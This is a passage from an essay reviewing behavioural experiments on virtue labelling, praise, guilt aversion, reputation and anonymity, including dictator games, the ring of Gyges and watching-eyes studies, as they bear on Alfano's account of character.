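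In an experiment, Donald Dutton and Robert Lake showed slides of interracial couples to students who considered themselves unprejudiced. They gave some of the students false readings indicating that the slides had strongly aroused them, which seemed to reveal hidden racism. As the students left with their payment, a black or a white beggar approached them. Those who had received the false readings gave more to the black beggar than the other students did. Monin and Miller say that people who are told they are prejudiced generally try to disprove it.

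In a 1980 study, Sherman and Gorkin used a riddle to trick people with egalitarian views into revealing a stereotype. A boy's father dies in a car accident, and the surgeon who sees the boy in hospital cries, "It's my son." Many participants failed to realise that the surgeon was his mother. They felt guilty and then expressed stronger feminist attitudes.

In both studies, people were attached to the opposite view of themselves and had an easy way to restore it. A boy who has heard for years that he is a thief may have no such view to defend. But the broader evidence is consistent with the two studies. Ferguson (2024) combined 132 effects from 14,443 people who had, or had not, first done something bad. In experiments that then measured good behaviour, people who had done something bad tended to compensate, doing more good than the others by about 0.27 standard deviations. Bad behaviour did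 not reliably lead to more bad behaviour under any conditions. Most people in these experiments learned something bad about themselves from their own actions rather than from a label, so the result is only indirect evidence about labels.

Alfano's own indirect evidence is weaker. He cites a study by Walton and Spencer in which students did worse on tests when reminded that they belonged to a group with a reputation for being stupid. But these students presumably wanted to do well and were anxious or distracted, which is quite different from wanting to fit a negative label. A large 2018 study of Dutch schoolchildren also failed to find the corresponding effect of stereotypes about girls and mathematics.

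The most serious case for Alfano comes from criminal justice, where a label may be official, public and lasting. Criminologists have long suspected that treating a young offender as a criminal can help make him one. In 2010, Anthony Petrosino and colleagues reviewed 29 controlled trials, with more than 7,000 young people, that compared formal processing by the justice system with diversion (releasing them or sending them to a programme outside the courts). Processing did not reduce later offending and seemed to increase it slightly.

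This is good evidence for diverting young offenders, but not for Alfano's explanation of why it works. A boy who goes to court may miss school, meet other offenders and find it harder to get a job. The police may also watch him more closely and so catch him more often. Some of the boys who avoided court got counselling or other help. Any of these could produce the difference even if the boy's opinion of himself never changed. There may be good reasons to avoid vice labels, including that they are often cruel, but the experiments don't show that people who hear them usually want to act accordingly.

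### Who is likely to benefit from praise?

Praising character is most likely to work when someone has just freely done a good deed and will soon have the chance to do something similar. Ferguson found that good deeds reliably led to more good deeds in only one type of experiment, where people who had agreed to one request to help others then received another. Kraut's donors were in a very similar position, so the compliment probably strengthened an existing tendency.

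Praise is likely to have no effect when the hearer doesn't believe it or doesn't care about having the trait, or when the next opportunity to act seems to have little to do with the trait, as with the request for household goods in Kraut's experiment.

The most likely harms are less well established. None of the licensing experiments Alfano discusses involved a compliment from another person, so they show at most that compliments could license bad behaviour. The risk should be greatest for someone who behaves well mainly to impress others and learns that she has already succeeded. Setbacks are a more immediate danger, particularly for young children and for tasks they will probably get wrong at first. A teacher who wants a five-year-old to help with the milk would do better to ask her to help, and to thank her for trying if she spills it.

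## Do people behave better because others expect it?

Public praise can change both how a person sees herself and what she thinks others expect of her, and Alfano relies on both effects in his dissertation. To isolate the effect of the expectation, researchers have to convey it without calling anyone virtuous. Economists have done this in games that strangers play for small sums of money, and psychologists have done it by giving teachers falsely high expectations of some pupils. On the whole, people in these experiments respond strongly to what others do and to their own promises, but much less, on average, to learning that somebody expects them to behave well.

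### What others do and what they think right

Bicchieri argues that people follow a norm when they expect others to follow it and believe that others think they should. People can have one of these beliefs without the other. For example, everyone in an office may agree that people ought to bring cakes, though nobody ever does.

In *Do the right thing*, Bicchieri and Xiao (2009) used dictator games, in which one player, the dictator, divides money with another player who has no say. They influenced what dictators believed other dictators did, and what they believed other dictators thought people should do. When the two beliefs conflicted, dictators tended to follow what they believed others did. Once Bicchieri and Xiao controlled for that belief, beliefs about what others thought was right made no significant difference.

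This supports Alfano's prediction that praising a whole group works better than praising one person. But the dictators learned only what other dictators did and thought. Nobody told them "we think *you* will share", which is closer to what a compliment conveys.

### How many people cooperate if others do?

Alfano's prediction about groups depends on many people cooperating when others do. In *Are people conditionally cooperative*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) classified half of their participants as conditional cooperators and a third as free riders.

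Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, used the same method with 140 students in Zurich. Each member of a group of four had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens while the group received 1.6. If everybody contributed everything, each would end up with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributed. But each member would earn most by keeping all her tokens, whatever the others did.

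The students filled in a table saying how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three. Fifty-five per cent gave more when the others gave more, and 23 per cent gave nothing whatever the others did. Another 12 per cent gave more up to a point and then less, and the rest showed no clear pattern. But most people did not fully match the others. A straight line fitted to all the tables gives roughly:

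contribution = 0.96 + 0.43 × average contribution of the others

The students also played ten rounds, in groups reshuffled each time, and stated what they expected the others to give. Contributions began at about 8 tokens and fell in all six sessions. Students based their expectations partly on what they had expected before and partly on what they had just seen. They usually gave a little less than they expected others to give, which lowered expectations for the next round.

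Suppose an announcement persuades everyone that the others will give 16 tokens. According to the formula, they will give about 7.8 on average. If they then expect 7.8, they will give 4.3, then 2.8, and eventually settle at about 1.7. The real decline was slower, because expectations adjusted gradually and the students were more cooperative than their tables implied. In the imaginary office kitchen, one announcement could keep the fund going indefinitely because everyone paid in full as soon as enough others did, but it can't sustain cooperation among people who only partly match one another's contributions.

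Gächter (2007) argues in *Conditional Cooperation* that conditional cooperators should be able to keep cooperation high if they know that the others in their group are cooperators too. A group label might help them know this, but it would have to be true.

### Not wanting to let someone down

These experiments concern what people expect of others, whereas the guilt aversion model concerns what people think others expect of them. In this model, people dislike letting someone down, and their dislike grows with how much they think that person was counting on them.

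Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, tested the idea with a game for two strangers, whom I'll call

Anna and Bill play a game for money. Anna can opt out, which gives them $5 each, or opt in and let Bill decide. He can then take $14 and leave her with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that pays her $12 unless it comes up one. Rolling costs Bill $4 and earns Anna $10 on average. If she gets nothing, she can't be sure whether he was selfish or she was unlucky.

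Let *p* be the probability of a roll that Bill thinks Anna has in mind. He then believes that she expects 10*p* dollars, which is how much he will disappoint her by if he doesn't roll. If each dollar of her disappointment is as unpleasant to him as losing *g* dollars, he will roll when:

10*gp* > 4

If *g* is 0.6, Bill will roll when he thinks Anna puts the probability above two thirds, and will otherwise keep the money. He cares equally about disappointing her in both cases, and only his belief about her expectations differs.

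The results seemed to fit. When the players couldn't send messages, people in Bill's position who rolled guessed that the Annas who had opted in put the probability at 54 per cent on average. Those who didn't roll guessed 40 per cent. Those who rolled guessed higher in all five versions of the experiment.

Messages from Bill to Anna raised the proportion of Bills who rolled from 44 to 67 per cent. Across the two versions that allowed such messages, 79 per cent of those who promised to roll did so, compared with 33 per cent of those who made no promise. But when Anna could write instead, only 39 per cent of the Bills rolled, slightly fewer than with no messages. This seems to count against Alfano's view, because a note from Anna was the best opportunity in the experiment to tell Bill that she trusted him. It isn't a clean test, though, because the Annas could write whatever they liked.

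Charness and Dufwenberg think that promises work by raising the other person's expectations, which makes people feel guiltier about disappointing them. Yet people who had promised guessed that Anna's expectations were only about eight percentage points higher than people who hadn't promised did, which looks too small to explain a 46-point gap in how often they rolled. But they were guessing about the average Anna, so those who had promised may have thought that their own partner expected more. People who already meant to roll may also have been more willing to promise.

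Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, separated the explanations by switching some partners after the messages were sent, so that some people faced a partner who had received a promise from somebody else. He concluded that changed expectations can't account for the effect of promises, and that people prefer to keep their word for its own sake. If so, the effect doesn't carry over to labelling, because the man whose colleagues toast his generosity hasn't promised them anything, although he comes closer to it if he replies by saying how much he enjoys giving.

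### Telling people what their partners expect

Charness and Dufwenberg asked people about their beliefs only after they had chosen, and intentions can influence beliefs just as beliefs can influence intentions. If Bill is kind and means to roll, he may assume that most people would, and that Anna assumes so too. If he is selfish, he may assume that most people are selfish and that Anna expects little. Psychologists call this tendency to project one's own attitudes onto others the false consensus effect.

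It could produce the whole pattern. Half of the Bills might always roll and half never roll, whatever Anna expects. If the first half guess that she puts the probability at 55 per cent and the second half guess 40 per cent, the figures will look much like the real ones, even though nobody acted out of guilt.

One remedy is to tell people what their partners actually expect. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues did this in three experiments with 455 students in Sweden and Norway (*Testing Guilt Aversion*, 2007). In the first, 84 students acted as dictators, each choosing how to split 120 Swedish kronor (about $15) with a stranger in another room. Before deciding, each dictator read the stranger's guess of how much dictators would give on average. The strangers had not known that their guesses would be passed on. They expected 32 per cent of the money on average and received 24 per cent. Dictators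 who read high guesses were no more generous than those who read low ones, with a correlation of −0.075 between guesses and gifts.

In the second experiment, the partner first decided whether to entrust the other player with 50 Norwegian kroner, which the experimenters multiplied by five. The correlation between the partner's guess and the amount returned was 0.085. The third experiment repeated Charness and Dufwenberg's game, and the correlation between the partner's guess and the other player's choice to roll the die was −0.071. Players who rolled had read an average guess of 42 per cent, and those who didn't had read an average of 46 per cent.

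Weighted by the number of pairs, the three correlations average about −0.01 (95 per cent confidence interval roughly −0.14 to 0.13). A strong average effect is therefore unlikely, but a weak one is possible. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded in the published version (2010) that guilt aversion is smaller than previously thought.

These experiments are less damaging to Alfano's theory than they look, because the guesses were only predictions. The partners could win money by guessing accurately, and a partner who guessed 50 per cent wasn't claiming to deserve half. She was guessing about dictators in general, not the one who read her guess. The dictators knew that she hadn't meant them to see it, so they may have felt free to ignore it. A public compliment, by contrast, is addressed to a particular person and often implies that the person should live up to it.

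An average near zero can also hide people who react in opposite ways. Theories of reciprocity predict that people will return less to a partner who expects more, as Engler, Kerschbamer and Page (2018) point out in *Guilt averse or reciprocal*. Someone who hands over money while expecting little back seems kinder than someone counting on a profit, and so seems to deserve more in return.

In *Guilt Aversion in (New) Games*, Attanasi, Rimbaud and Villeval (2023) let people base their decisions on what another player expected. They classified 26 per cent as guilt-averse, twice as many as showed all other unselfish responses to expectations combined. So guilt aversion seems to be real, but most people in these games didn't show it.

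One of their results supports Alfano's account. Guilt-averse people tried to meet a player's expectations even when that player had nothing to gain or lose from their decision. Many people who hear a compliment are in the same position. For example, the dinner guests who hear a woman called generous will probably never receive her money.

Attanasi and colleagues also report earlier findings that dictators give less when they think recipients expect too little or too much, and that guilt aversion is more likely when expectations seem legitimate. Calling an occasional donor a saint might therefore not make him more generous, even if he believes his friends mean it, because he thinks they expect too much.

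### Trust as a reason to be reliable

People may also meet expectations because they want others to think well of them. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in 1995 that trusting someone gives them this reason to prove reliable. If Anna lends Bill her car, she shows him, and anyone who hears about it, that she thinks he will bring it back. Bill wants to keep her good opinion, so he has a reason to return the car even if he isn't especially honest, and Anna can sensibly lend it without being sure that he is. Pettit calls this readiness to respond to trust "trust-responsiveness", and distinguishes it from virtues that would make Bill trustworthy anyway.

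Anna achieves what Alfano's teacher is trying to achieve, but she doesn't have to say anything false. Her good opinion is also easier to believe because she is risking her car on it. The method fails if Bill realises that she lent him the car only to make him behave, because the loan would then not show a good opinion that he could try to keep.

Guilt and the desire for esteem should lead to different conduct when nobody can find out what a person did. The Swedish dictators decided behind a screen and sealed their money in envelopes, so neither their partners nor the experimenters could tell who had given what. A dictator who wanted only esteem had no reason to meet her partner's expectations. The result therefore counts against guilt aversion but is little evidence for or against Pettit's argument. Ellingsen and colleagues suggest that pride and shame may explain some of the generosity they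 saw.

Michael Bacharach, Gerardo Guerra and Daniel Zizzo tested trust-responsiveness in a 2007 article, *The self-fulfilling property of trust*. They asked people how confident they were that their partners would repay their trust, and asked the partners to guess how confident those people were. Partners who believed that others trusted them more were more likely to repay that trust.

Projection could explain this too. The researchers gave the partners some real information, but Ellingsen and colleagues note that it was the average prediction of people they weren't paired with. The article also doesn't report whether that average was correlated with what the partners did. Such a correlation would be better evidence, because the partners couldn't have projected their own intentions onto a number the experimenters gave them.

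### Teachers' expectations

For intellectual virtues such as being hard-working, Alfano's 2013 book draws on research on self-fulfilling prophecies in schools, especially the work of the psychologist Robert Rosenthal. In 1968, Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson published a study of a Californian primary school. They gave the pupils an intelligence test and told the teachers that it had identified children who were about to make unusual progress. In fact, they had picked these children, about a fifth of the pupils, at random.

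By the end of the school year, the chosen children had gained 12.2 IQ points on average and the others 8.4. Nearly all the difference came from the first two grades. Chosen first graders gained about 27 points and their classmates 12. But the two grades together had only 19 chosen children, and critics doubted that the test was suitable for children so young. After another year, with new teachers, the younger chosen children had lost their advantage.

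Nobody told the children what the teachers had heard. Rosenthal's explanation is that teachers are warmer towards pupils they think promising, and give them harder material, more chances to answer and more feedback. A child can learn more from this without thinking better of herself or wanting to justify her teacher's hopes. The prophecy can therefore fulfil itself without the child knowing what her teacher expects, whereas Alfano's social route depends on people perceiving what others expect of them. An IQ test is also a poor measure of intellectual virtue, since a child's score may rise because her teacher explained more, rather than because she became more diligent or curious.

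Later research found smaller effects. In 1984, Stephen Raudenbush combined 18 experiments and found that giving teachers false information about pupils affected the pupils' IQ scores mainly when the teachers had known them for about two weeks or less beforehand. Teachers who had seen more of a child's work apparently trusted their own judgement. This fits Alfano's requirement that a label be plausible, although here the teacher, rather than the pupil, had to find it plausible.

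Lee Jussim and Kent Harber reviewed 35 years of this research in 2005 and concluded that self-fulfilling prophecies do occur in classrooms but are usually small. Typical correlations were 0.1 to 0.2, which correspond to 1 to 4 per cent of the variance in pupils' results. Teachers' expectations may predict those results mostly because the expectations are accurate, as teachers expect more of children who are already doing well. Jussim and Harber thought the effects might be much stronger for pupils from stigmatised groups. They also found that the effects were more likely to fade than to build up over the years.

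### The feedback loop

That last finding matters for the loop Alfano described to Cascade, in which the labelled person acts well and so confirms the labeller's opinion of her. If this makes people expect even more of her, and she improves again, a single compliment could have lasting effects.

Whether the improvement lasts depends on how much of it survives each round of the loop. Suppose a teacher's expectations of a pupil rise by 10 points and the pupil improves by 4. If the teacher then adjusts her expectations to match, they will be only 4 points higher than at the start. At the same rate, the pupil will keep only 1.6 points of her improvement in the next round and 0.64 in the one after. The loop operates exactly as Alfano says, but the improvement disappears. It would last only if the pupil improved by as much as the teacher expected, or if something else, such as habit, sustained it.

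Fischbacher and Gächter came closest to recording a whole feedback loop under controlled conditions, because they measured participants' expectations and contributions in every round. But both fell over time, and the expectations were about what others would give, not what others expected of the participant.

The sociologist Ray Rist, whom Alfano also discusses, observed something closer to Alfano's loop in a study published in 1970. By the eighth day of school, a kindergarten teacher had divided her class between three tables according to how able she thought the children were. Rist believed she was judging largely by their appearance and family background. She gave most of her attention to the first table. The first-grade teacher kept much the same groups, based on the children's kindergarten work, and the second-grade teacher could cite their reading scores. The kindergarten teacher's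 impression had become a record that later teachers had good reason to believe. But Rist followed only one class, and the teacher hadn't assigned the children to tables at random, so he couldn't tell how much of the difference between them she had caused and how much was already there.

For moral conduct, the evidence covers only parts of the loop. In Charness and Dufwenberg's game, each player decides once, so good conduct cannot raise anybody's expectations. The labelling experiments measure what the praised person does later, but not whether those who see it then expect more of her. To observe the whole loop, researchers would have to choose at random whom to praise, then record for several months how those people behave, what others expect of them, and what they think others expect.

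## How can a stable disposition be told from a response to expectations?

A woman who gives because her friends expect it looks the same as a woman who would give anyway, as long as the friends are watching. The oldest proposal for telling them apart is to ask what each would do if nobody could see her.

### The ring of Gyges

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells the story of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a ring that can make him invisible. Gyges seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon then imagines giving such a ring to a just man and another to an unjust man, and claims that both would steal, kill and sleep with whomever they liked. If he is right, the just man acted justly only because it was unsafe to do otherwise.

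Glaucon reports a common opinion so that Socrates can answer it, and Plato rejects it. Case (2022), in *Why be Moral?*, explains that Plato thinks people should do what is right even when they could escape punishment. That is a claim about how people should act, but the ring can also be used to ask how they would act.

Alfano restates Glaucon's story of the ring as an argument against character traits. An honest person would act honestly in situations that never arise as well as in those that do. Nobody would act honestly with the ring. So nobody is honest. The first premise follows from what a disposition is, but Glaucon supports the second only with a story.

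The story would also make a poor experiment, because the ring both hides Gyges and puts a kingdom within his reach. A shepherd who never stole a sheep, even when nobody was watching, might still kill for a throne. A fair test would keep the temptation the same and change only whether anyone could see him.

Glaucon later proposes a different test that comes closer to this. He imagines a just man whom everyone believes to be unjust, all his life. Glaucon says that a man who seems just receives honours and rewards, so we can't know whether he is just for their sake. This is the reverse of virtue labelling, since the pupils in the classroom experiment had a reputation for tidiness without the trait.

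### Three people who behave alike

In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, the economists Bénabou and Tirole explain why ordinary good conduct can't show whether someone has a stable disposition or is responding to expectations. In their model, people do good partly because they care about the cause, partly for material rewards and partly because of what the deed suggests about them. An observer learns only that these motives together were strong enough to produce the deed. People also differ in how much they care about their image, so the more public a good deed is, the less it reveals about whether the person cares about the cause.

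A simplified version leaves out material rewards. Suppose that a good deed costs someone *c*, in time, money or trouble. Let *v* be how much she cares about the people it would help, *r* what it would do for her reputation if others saw it, *p* the chance that they will see it, and *i* what it would do for her opinion of herself. She acts if:

*v* + *pr* + *i* > *c*

Bénabou and Tirole don't separate *r* from *i*. They point out that people remember what they did better than why they did it, so they later have to judge themselves by their deeds, much as a stranger would. Separating the two is useful here because a person can avoid strangers' judgment more easily than her own.

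Suppose the deed costs 5, and consider three people with different motives:

| | *v* | *r* | *i* | Total when seen | Total when unseen | Total when unseen and able to avoid knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 6 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Ben | 1 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Cara | 1 | 1 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 1 |

When others are sure to see them, all three score 9 and act, so years of watching them in public would reveal no difference. When nobody can see them, Ben's score falls to 3 and he stops, but Anna and Cara carry on. The ring therefore distinguishes Ben from the other two, but not Anna from Cara, who acts because she wants to keep thinking of herself as a good person.

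The last column separates those two by also removing the threat to a person's self-image, since she can avoid finding out whether anyone will suffer if she does nothing. Cara can then keep both her money and her good opinion of herself. Anna cares about what happens to other people, so she finds out and acts. But if Cara thinks a good person would check, she will check too, and the test won't separate them.

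Ben resembles the man whose colleagues toast his generosity, and Cara resembles a pupil who has come to believe that she is tidy. No such test can show whether Cara's conduct could count as virtue, which is a philosophical question.

The result also depends on how much sacrifice the deed requires. If the sacrifice were 8, all three would still do the deed in public, but none would do it unseen, because no one's score would exceed 8 (Anna's would be 7 and Cara's 8). An observer might conclude that Anna had never cared, although she cares six times as much as Ben does. People who fail when unseen may have faced too great a sacrifice, as Gyges perhaps did.

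### When nobody can tell who gave

The closest laboratory equivalent of the ring is an anonymous dictator game. *What you don't know won't hurt me* (Dana, Cain and Dawes, 2006) reports that dictators in ordinary versions of the game give away 20 to 30 per cent of the money on average. *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera* (2017) reports that Hoffman, McCabe and Smith found that gifts shrank as anonymity increased. It also reports that when Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren combined anonymity with high stakes and money that the dictators had earned, the dictators kept everything 97 per cent of the time.

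The 97 per cent figure fits Glaucon's view, but, like his story, it doesn't show how much of the selfishness came from being unseen. People who have earned their money may think they deserve to keep it, and larger sums are harder to give up.

Anonymity can also hide the person in need. Alfano describes experiments by Bohnet and Frey in which dictators gave more when they knew who the recipient was, even though the recipient couldn't identify them. Charness and Gneezy found that knowing just the recipient's surname was enough to make dictators give more. In the model, such details raise *v* and leave *p* unchanged. If an experimenter hides both players from each other, gifts may fall because dictators no longer fear being seen, or because they care less about a recipient they know nothing about.

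The available options also affect what counts as mean. Bardsley and List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, let dictators take money from the other player as well as give it, and gifts fell significantly. A dictator who could have taken money and didn't may feel that she has already behaved decently. She presumably cares about the other player as much as before, but she no longer has to give anything to look decent to others or to herself.

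Even when the players can't identify one another, they know they are in an experiment. A forum post, *Are all dictator game results artifacts?*, suggests that their choices may be meant to show the experimenter, the other player or themselves what sort of people they are. In 2013, Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer ran the game at bus stops in Las Vegas. A passer-by who claimed to be in a hurry gave casino chips to someone waiting near another stranger. None of the people who thought this was an ordinary encounter shared the chips, but people who knew it was an experiment often did.

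This suggests that a laboratory never gives people quite the privacy of Gyges's ring, but it doesn't show that they stop caring about others when they leave. Few of us think we owe a stranger half of a lucky find, so people had little reason to share the chips. Whether they helped a stranger who had fallen over at the bus stop would have been a better test of kindness.

### Paying to remain unknown

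Dana and colleagues found a more revealing test than anonymity. They asked 40 students at Carnegie Mellon University to divide $10 with an anonymous receiver who didn't yet know about the game. After the students had decided, the experimenters offered them $9 to leave the game. If a student accepted, the receiver would get nothing and never learn about the money.

Eleven of the 40 dictators took the offer, as did 9 of 21 in a second study, even though a dictator who cared only about money could instead have kept all $10, and one who wanted to help could have kept $9 and given away $1.

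The second study also included a private version of the game. Any gift would reach the receiver with a note describing it as an additional payment for taking part, so the receiver would never know that anyone had made a choice. Only 1 of 24 dictators left this version. If people had left the game to escape a difficult decision, or merely because the experimenters suggested it, they should have left the private version just as often. They seem to have left to keep the receiver from knowing about the choice.

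Across the two ordinary games, 43 of the 61 dictators first decided to give something, but 17 of those 43 then left. So about two fifths of the apparent givers, like Ben, were willing to give only if the receiver would know about the choice. The other 26 went through with their gifts, as Anna or Cara would.

A few dictators who had decided to give nothing also paid $1 to leave, which is odd for selfish people. Dana and colleagues explain this with a formula much like the one in the guilt aversion model. If a dictator thinks the receiver expects $5, and each dollar by which she falls short feels like losing *a* dollars, keeping all the money is worth 10 − 5*a* to her, while leaving is worth 9. If *a* is between 0.2 and 1, she would give nothing if she stayed, but she prefers to pay $1 to leave so that the receiver expects nothing.

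This formula fits less well with Ellingsen and colleagues' finding that dictators who learned of higher expectations didn't give more. Perhaps people mind others knowing they had a choice, and care much less about exactly how much the other person hoped to get.

Dana and colleagues draw a distinction from the story of Gyges that explains why anonymity is a weaker test than it seems. An anonymous dictator can't be identified, but the receiver still knows that somebody kept the money, and the dictator knows it was her. Gyges could also stop people from noticing that there was anyone to blame. The quiet exit lets dictators do something similar.

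DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, tested the idea in a door-to-door fundraising campaign. Their collectors approached 7,668 households near Chicago on behalf of either a well-known local children's hospital or an unfamiliar out-of-state charity. Some households got no warning. Others found a flyer on the door a day earlier giving the hour of the visit, and some of these flyers had a box residents could tick if they didn't want to be disturbed.

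Without a flyer, 41 per cent of households opened the door. The plain flyer reduced that share by about a tenth, and the flyer with the box reduced it by nearly a quarter, counting households that ticked the box as not opening. The plain flyer didn't reduce giving, but the flyer with the box cut the share of households that gave by 28 per cent for the hospital and 40 per cent for the other charity, from starting levels of 7 and 5 per cent respectively.

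Almost all of this decline was in gifts of $10 or less. Larger gifts rose slightly, though not significantly. One would expect this if some people give small sums to get rid of a collector and others give larger sums because they like the charity. People who wanted to donate but not to talk to a collector could have sent money by post or online, yet only one household did.

From these results and a separate set of surveys, DellaVigna and colleagues estimated that three quarters of the people approached did not care about these charities, and that half of those who gave would have preferred to avoid the collector. These estimates depend on the assumptions of their statistical model and concern two particular charities. A woman who hides from the hospital's collector may give willingly to a cancer charity every month, and DellaVigna and colleagues warn that people may have different motives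 for their regular giving.

Voting offers a similar test on a national scale. Bénabou and Tirole describe Patricia Funk's research on the introduction of postal voting in Switzerland, which made voting easier but also meant that neighbours could no longer see who went to vote. Turnout did not rise overall, and it fell in small communes. If people had voted only because they cared about the result, turnout should have risen. Some villagers had apparently been voting partly because others would notice if they didn't.

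### Pictures of eyes

Some psychologists have tried to change people's sense of being watched without adding a watcher. Alfano's dissertation emphasizes these experiments. In one, Bateson, Nettle and Roberts put a picture above the honesty box in a university tearoom, alternating each week between flowers and a pair of eyes. People paid 2.76 times as much for their drinks in the weeks with eyes. In another, three dots arranged like a face made people give more in a dictator game, and the effect vanished when the experimenters turned the dots upside down.

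Alfano ran his own version with 96 volunteers, who could keep tokens or contribute them to a group. Volunteers whose tokens showed a trustworthy or dominant face contributed roughly two thirds to three quarters of them, compared with 32 per cent for tokens showing flowers and 19 per cent for those showing an untrustworthy face. With 16 people for each picture, differences this large are hard to believe. By 2018, Alfano had become much more sceptical of effects from incidental cues.

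Later experiments have often found no effect. Rotella, Sparks and colleagues (2021) failed to replicate it in *No effect of ‘watching eyes’*. They had also hoped to confirm an earlier finding that being observed matters more to people who are generally less helpful, as one would expect if such people are more like Ben than Anna. *No evidence that a range of artificial monitoring cues influence online donations* reports another failure, with several kinds of cue. *“Watching Eyes” Triggers Third-Party Punishment* cites two more studies, one in which eyes didn't reduce dishonesty and one in which they didn't increase donations to charity outside the laboratory.

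Meta-analyses disagree partly because they measure different things. In 2017, Stephanie Northover and colleagues combined 26 experiments on how much people gave and 27 on whether they gave at all, and found no overall effect of artificial eyes on either. But *Watching eyes do not stop dogs stealing food* cites a later meta-analysis in which eyes did reduce antisocial behaviour such as littering. Pictures of eyes may remind people of a rule they already accept, and so discourage littering more than they encourage giving. A 2025 study, *Imagined eye cue increased altruistic behavior toward charity instead of stranger*, suggests that the effect also depends on who benefits.

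None of this is much evidence about whether reputation matters. Ben wants real people to think well of him, so he could care about his reputation and still ignore a poster. There is better evidence that people act more generously when they know that others will learn of their choices.

### Choosing not to know

In the last column of the table, people can avoid learning whether they are doing harm. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang created this situation in an experiment published in 2007. In the basic version, a dictator could take $6 and leave the other player $1, or take $5 and leave $5. About three quarters of dictators chose the equal split.

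In a second version, the dictators still knew that one option would pay them $6 and the other $5, but not what the other player would get. The $6 option was equally likely to leave the other player $1 or $5. Dictators could find out which at no cost by clicking a button, and the other player wouldn't know whether they had. Over 40 per cent didn't click. Among the dictators whose $6 option would in fact leave the other player $1, fewer than 40 per cent chose the equal split.

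The two versions offered the same amounts, and the dictators could make the equal split just as easily in both. Many people who would share when they could see the harm evidently preferred not to see it. Bénabou and Tirole take this as a sign of concern for self-image. But not looking would also suit Ben, because the other player couldn't tell a dictator who had knowingly been selfish from one who hadn't looked, so the experiment isn't a pure test of Cara's motives.

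In 2023, Linh Vu and colleagues combined the results of later experiments of this kind, with over 6,000 participants. When people could avoid learning how their choice would affect someone else, 40 per cent did, and altruistic choices were about 16 percentage points less common than when everyone had the information. People who chose to find out were more altruistic than people who received the information automatically, as we would expect if those who want to help are the ones who look. But some of those who don't look may be in a hurry or not paying attention.

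The psychologist Samuel Gaertner observed similar avoidance outside the laboratory in 1973. A black man telephoned white liberals and conservatives, pretending to have dialed the wrong number, and said he had just used his last dime. He then asked them to call a tow truck. Liberals were more likely to help if they heard the request, but also more likely to hang up before he could make it. Gaertner thought they were more anxious not to appear racist. Someone who mainly wanted to help the driver would have stayed on the line.

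### Honesty that nobody can check

To test honesty, researchers need a situation in which people can lie without being caught. They usually ask people to roll a die or toss a coin in private, report the result and collect more money for some results than for others. The researchers can't tell whether a particular person lied, but they know how the reports should be distributed if everybody told the truth.

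Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined 90 such studies in 2019, covering more than 44,000 people in 47 countries. On average, people passed up about three quarters of the extra money they could have gained by lying. Glaucon's prediction that everyone takes whatever he safely can is wrong, at least for small sums.

Abeler and colleagues concluded that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. For instance, some people who lie about a die roll claim the second-best number instead of the best, presumably because it looks less suspicious. A person can therefore worry about appearances even when nobody can detect the lie.

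The method also shows why such experiments can't identify honest individuals. Suppose that 100 people toss a coin, heads pays $5, and 70 report heads. Only about 50 should have got heads, so about 20 of those who got tails probably lied, but nothing distinguishes them from the people who reported heads truthfully. The 30 who reported tails told the truth this time and gave up $5, but any of them might have lied for $50.

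People don't always become less honest when more money is at stake. In an experiment published in 2019 by Alain Cohn and colleagues, research assistants handed in more than 17,000 apparently lost wallets to employees at hotels, banks, post offices and other places in 40 countries. Each wallet was transparent and held business cards with the owner's email address. Employees contacted the owner in 40 per cent of cases when the wallet held no money and in 51 per cent when it held about $13. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tried about $94, and the rate rose to 72 per cent.

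This is hard to explain by selfishness or fear of being caught. In a separate survey, people said keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it had more money in it, which suggests that many of the employees were like Cara. But the wallets normally contained a key, which was valuable only to the owner. When Cohn and colleagues left the key out, employees were about nine percentage points less likely to contact the owner. This difference looks more like concern for the owner.

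The employees weren't wholly unobserved, since the person who handed in the wallet knew they had it. They may have thought that he or the owner would come back for it. The experiment therefore keeps *p* low but can't reduce it to zero.

### When the watcher moves inside

So far, Anna, Ben and Cara have had fixed motives, but people's motives change. Suppose that after several years of helping for the sake of his reputation, Ben comes to like the people he helps, and his *v* rises from 1 to 4. He now scores 4 + 2 = 6 when unseen, so he acts. His disposition to help began as a response to expectations, but it no longer depends on them.

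According to Alfano, Epicurus taught a way to bring about such a change. He advised his followers to choose some good man and live as if that man were watching. On this reading, beginners needed an imagined watcher and perhaps a statue to remind them, but fully trained Epicureans needed neither because they would be just as good with no one present.

Alfano compares this with Jeremy Bentham's Panopticon, an eighteenth-century design for a prison in which a guard in a central tower could look into any cell without the prisoners knowing when. On Alfano's account, Bentham wanted to control the prisoners' conduct rather than reform their characters. Both schemes make people feel watched, but their effects should differ once that feeling goes. An Epicurean whose training has worked will behave as before, whereas a prisoner who learns that the tower is empty has no reason to, unless years of obedience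 have become a habit.

There is some experimental evidence for such habits. In a 2016 study, Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand had some people play long series of games with the same partners, so that cooperating benefited them. Others played series that usually ended too soon for cooperation to benefit them. Everyone then played anonymous one-off games with strangers. People from the long series were more generous and more trusting, although they no longer had anything to gain from it. But the habit formed within a single session, and the experimenters didn't test how long it would last.

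An imagined audience also makes it harder to distinguish Ben from Cara. Bénabou and Tirole quote Adam Smith's idea that we judge our own conduct as we imagine a fair and impartial spectator would. If Cara's good opinion of herself is really the approval of such a spectator, she is perhaps like Ben, except that her audience is always with her. She will still act well when she is alone, but she may stop if she joins a group that admires something else and gradually comes to judge herself by its standards.

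### Testing one person

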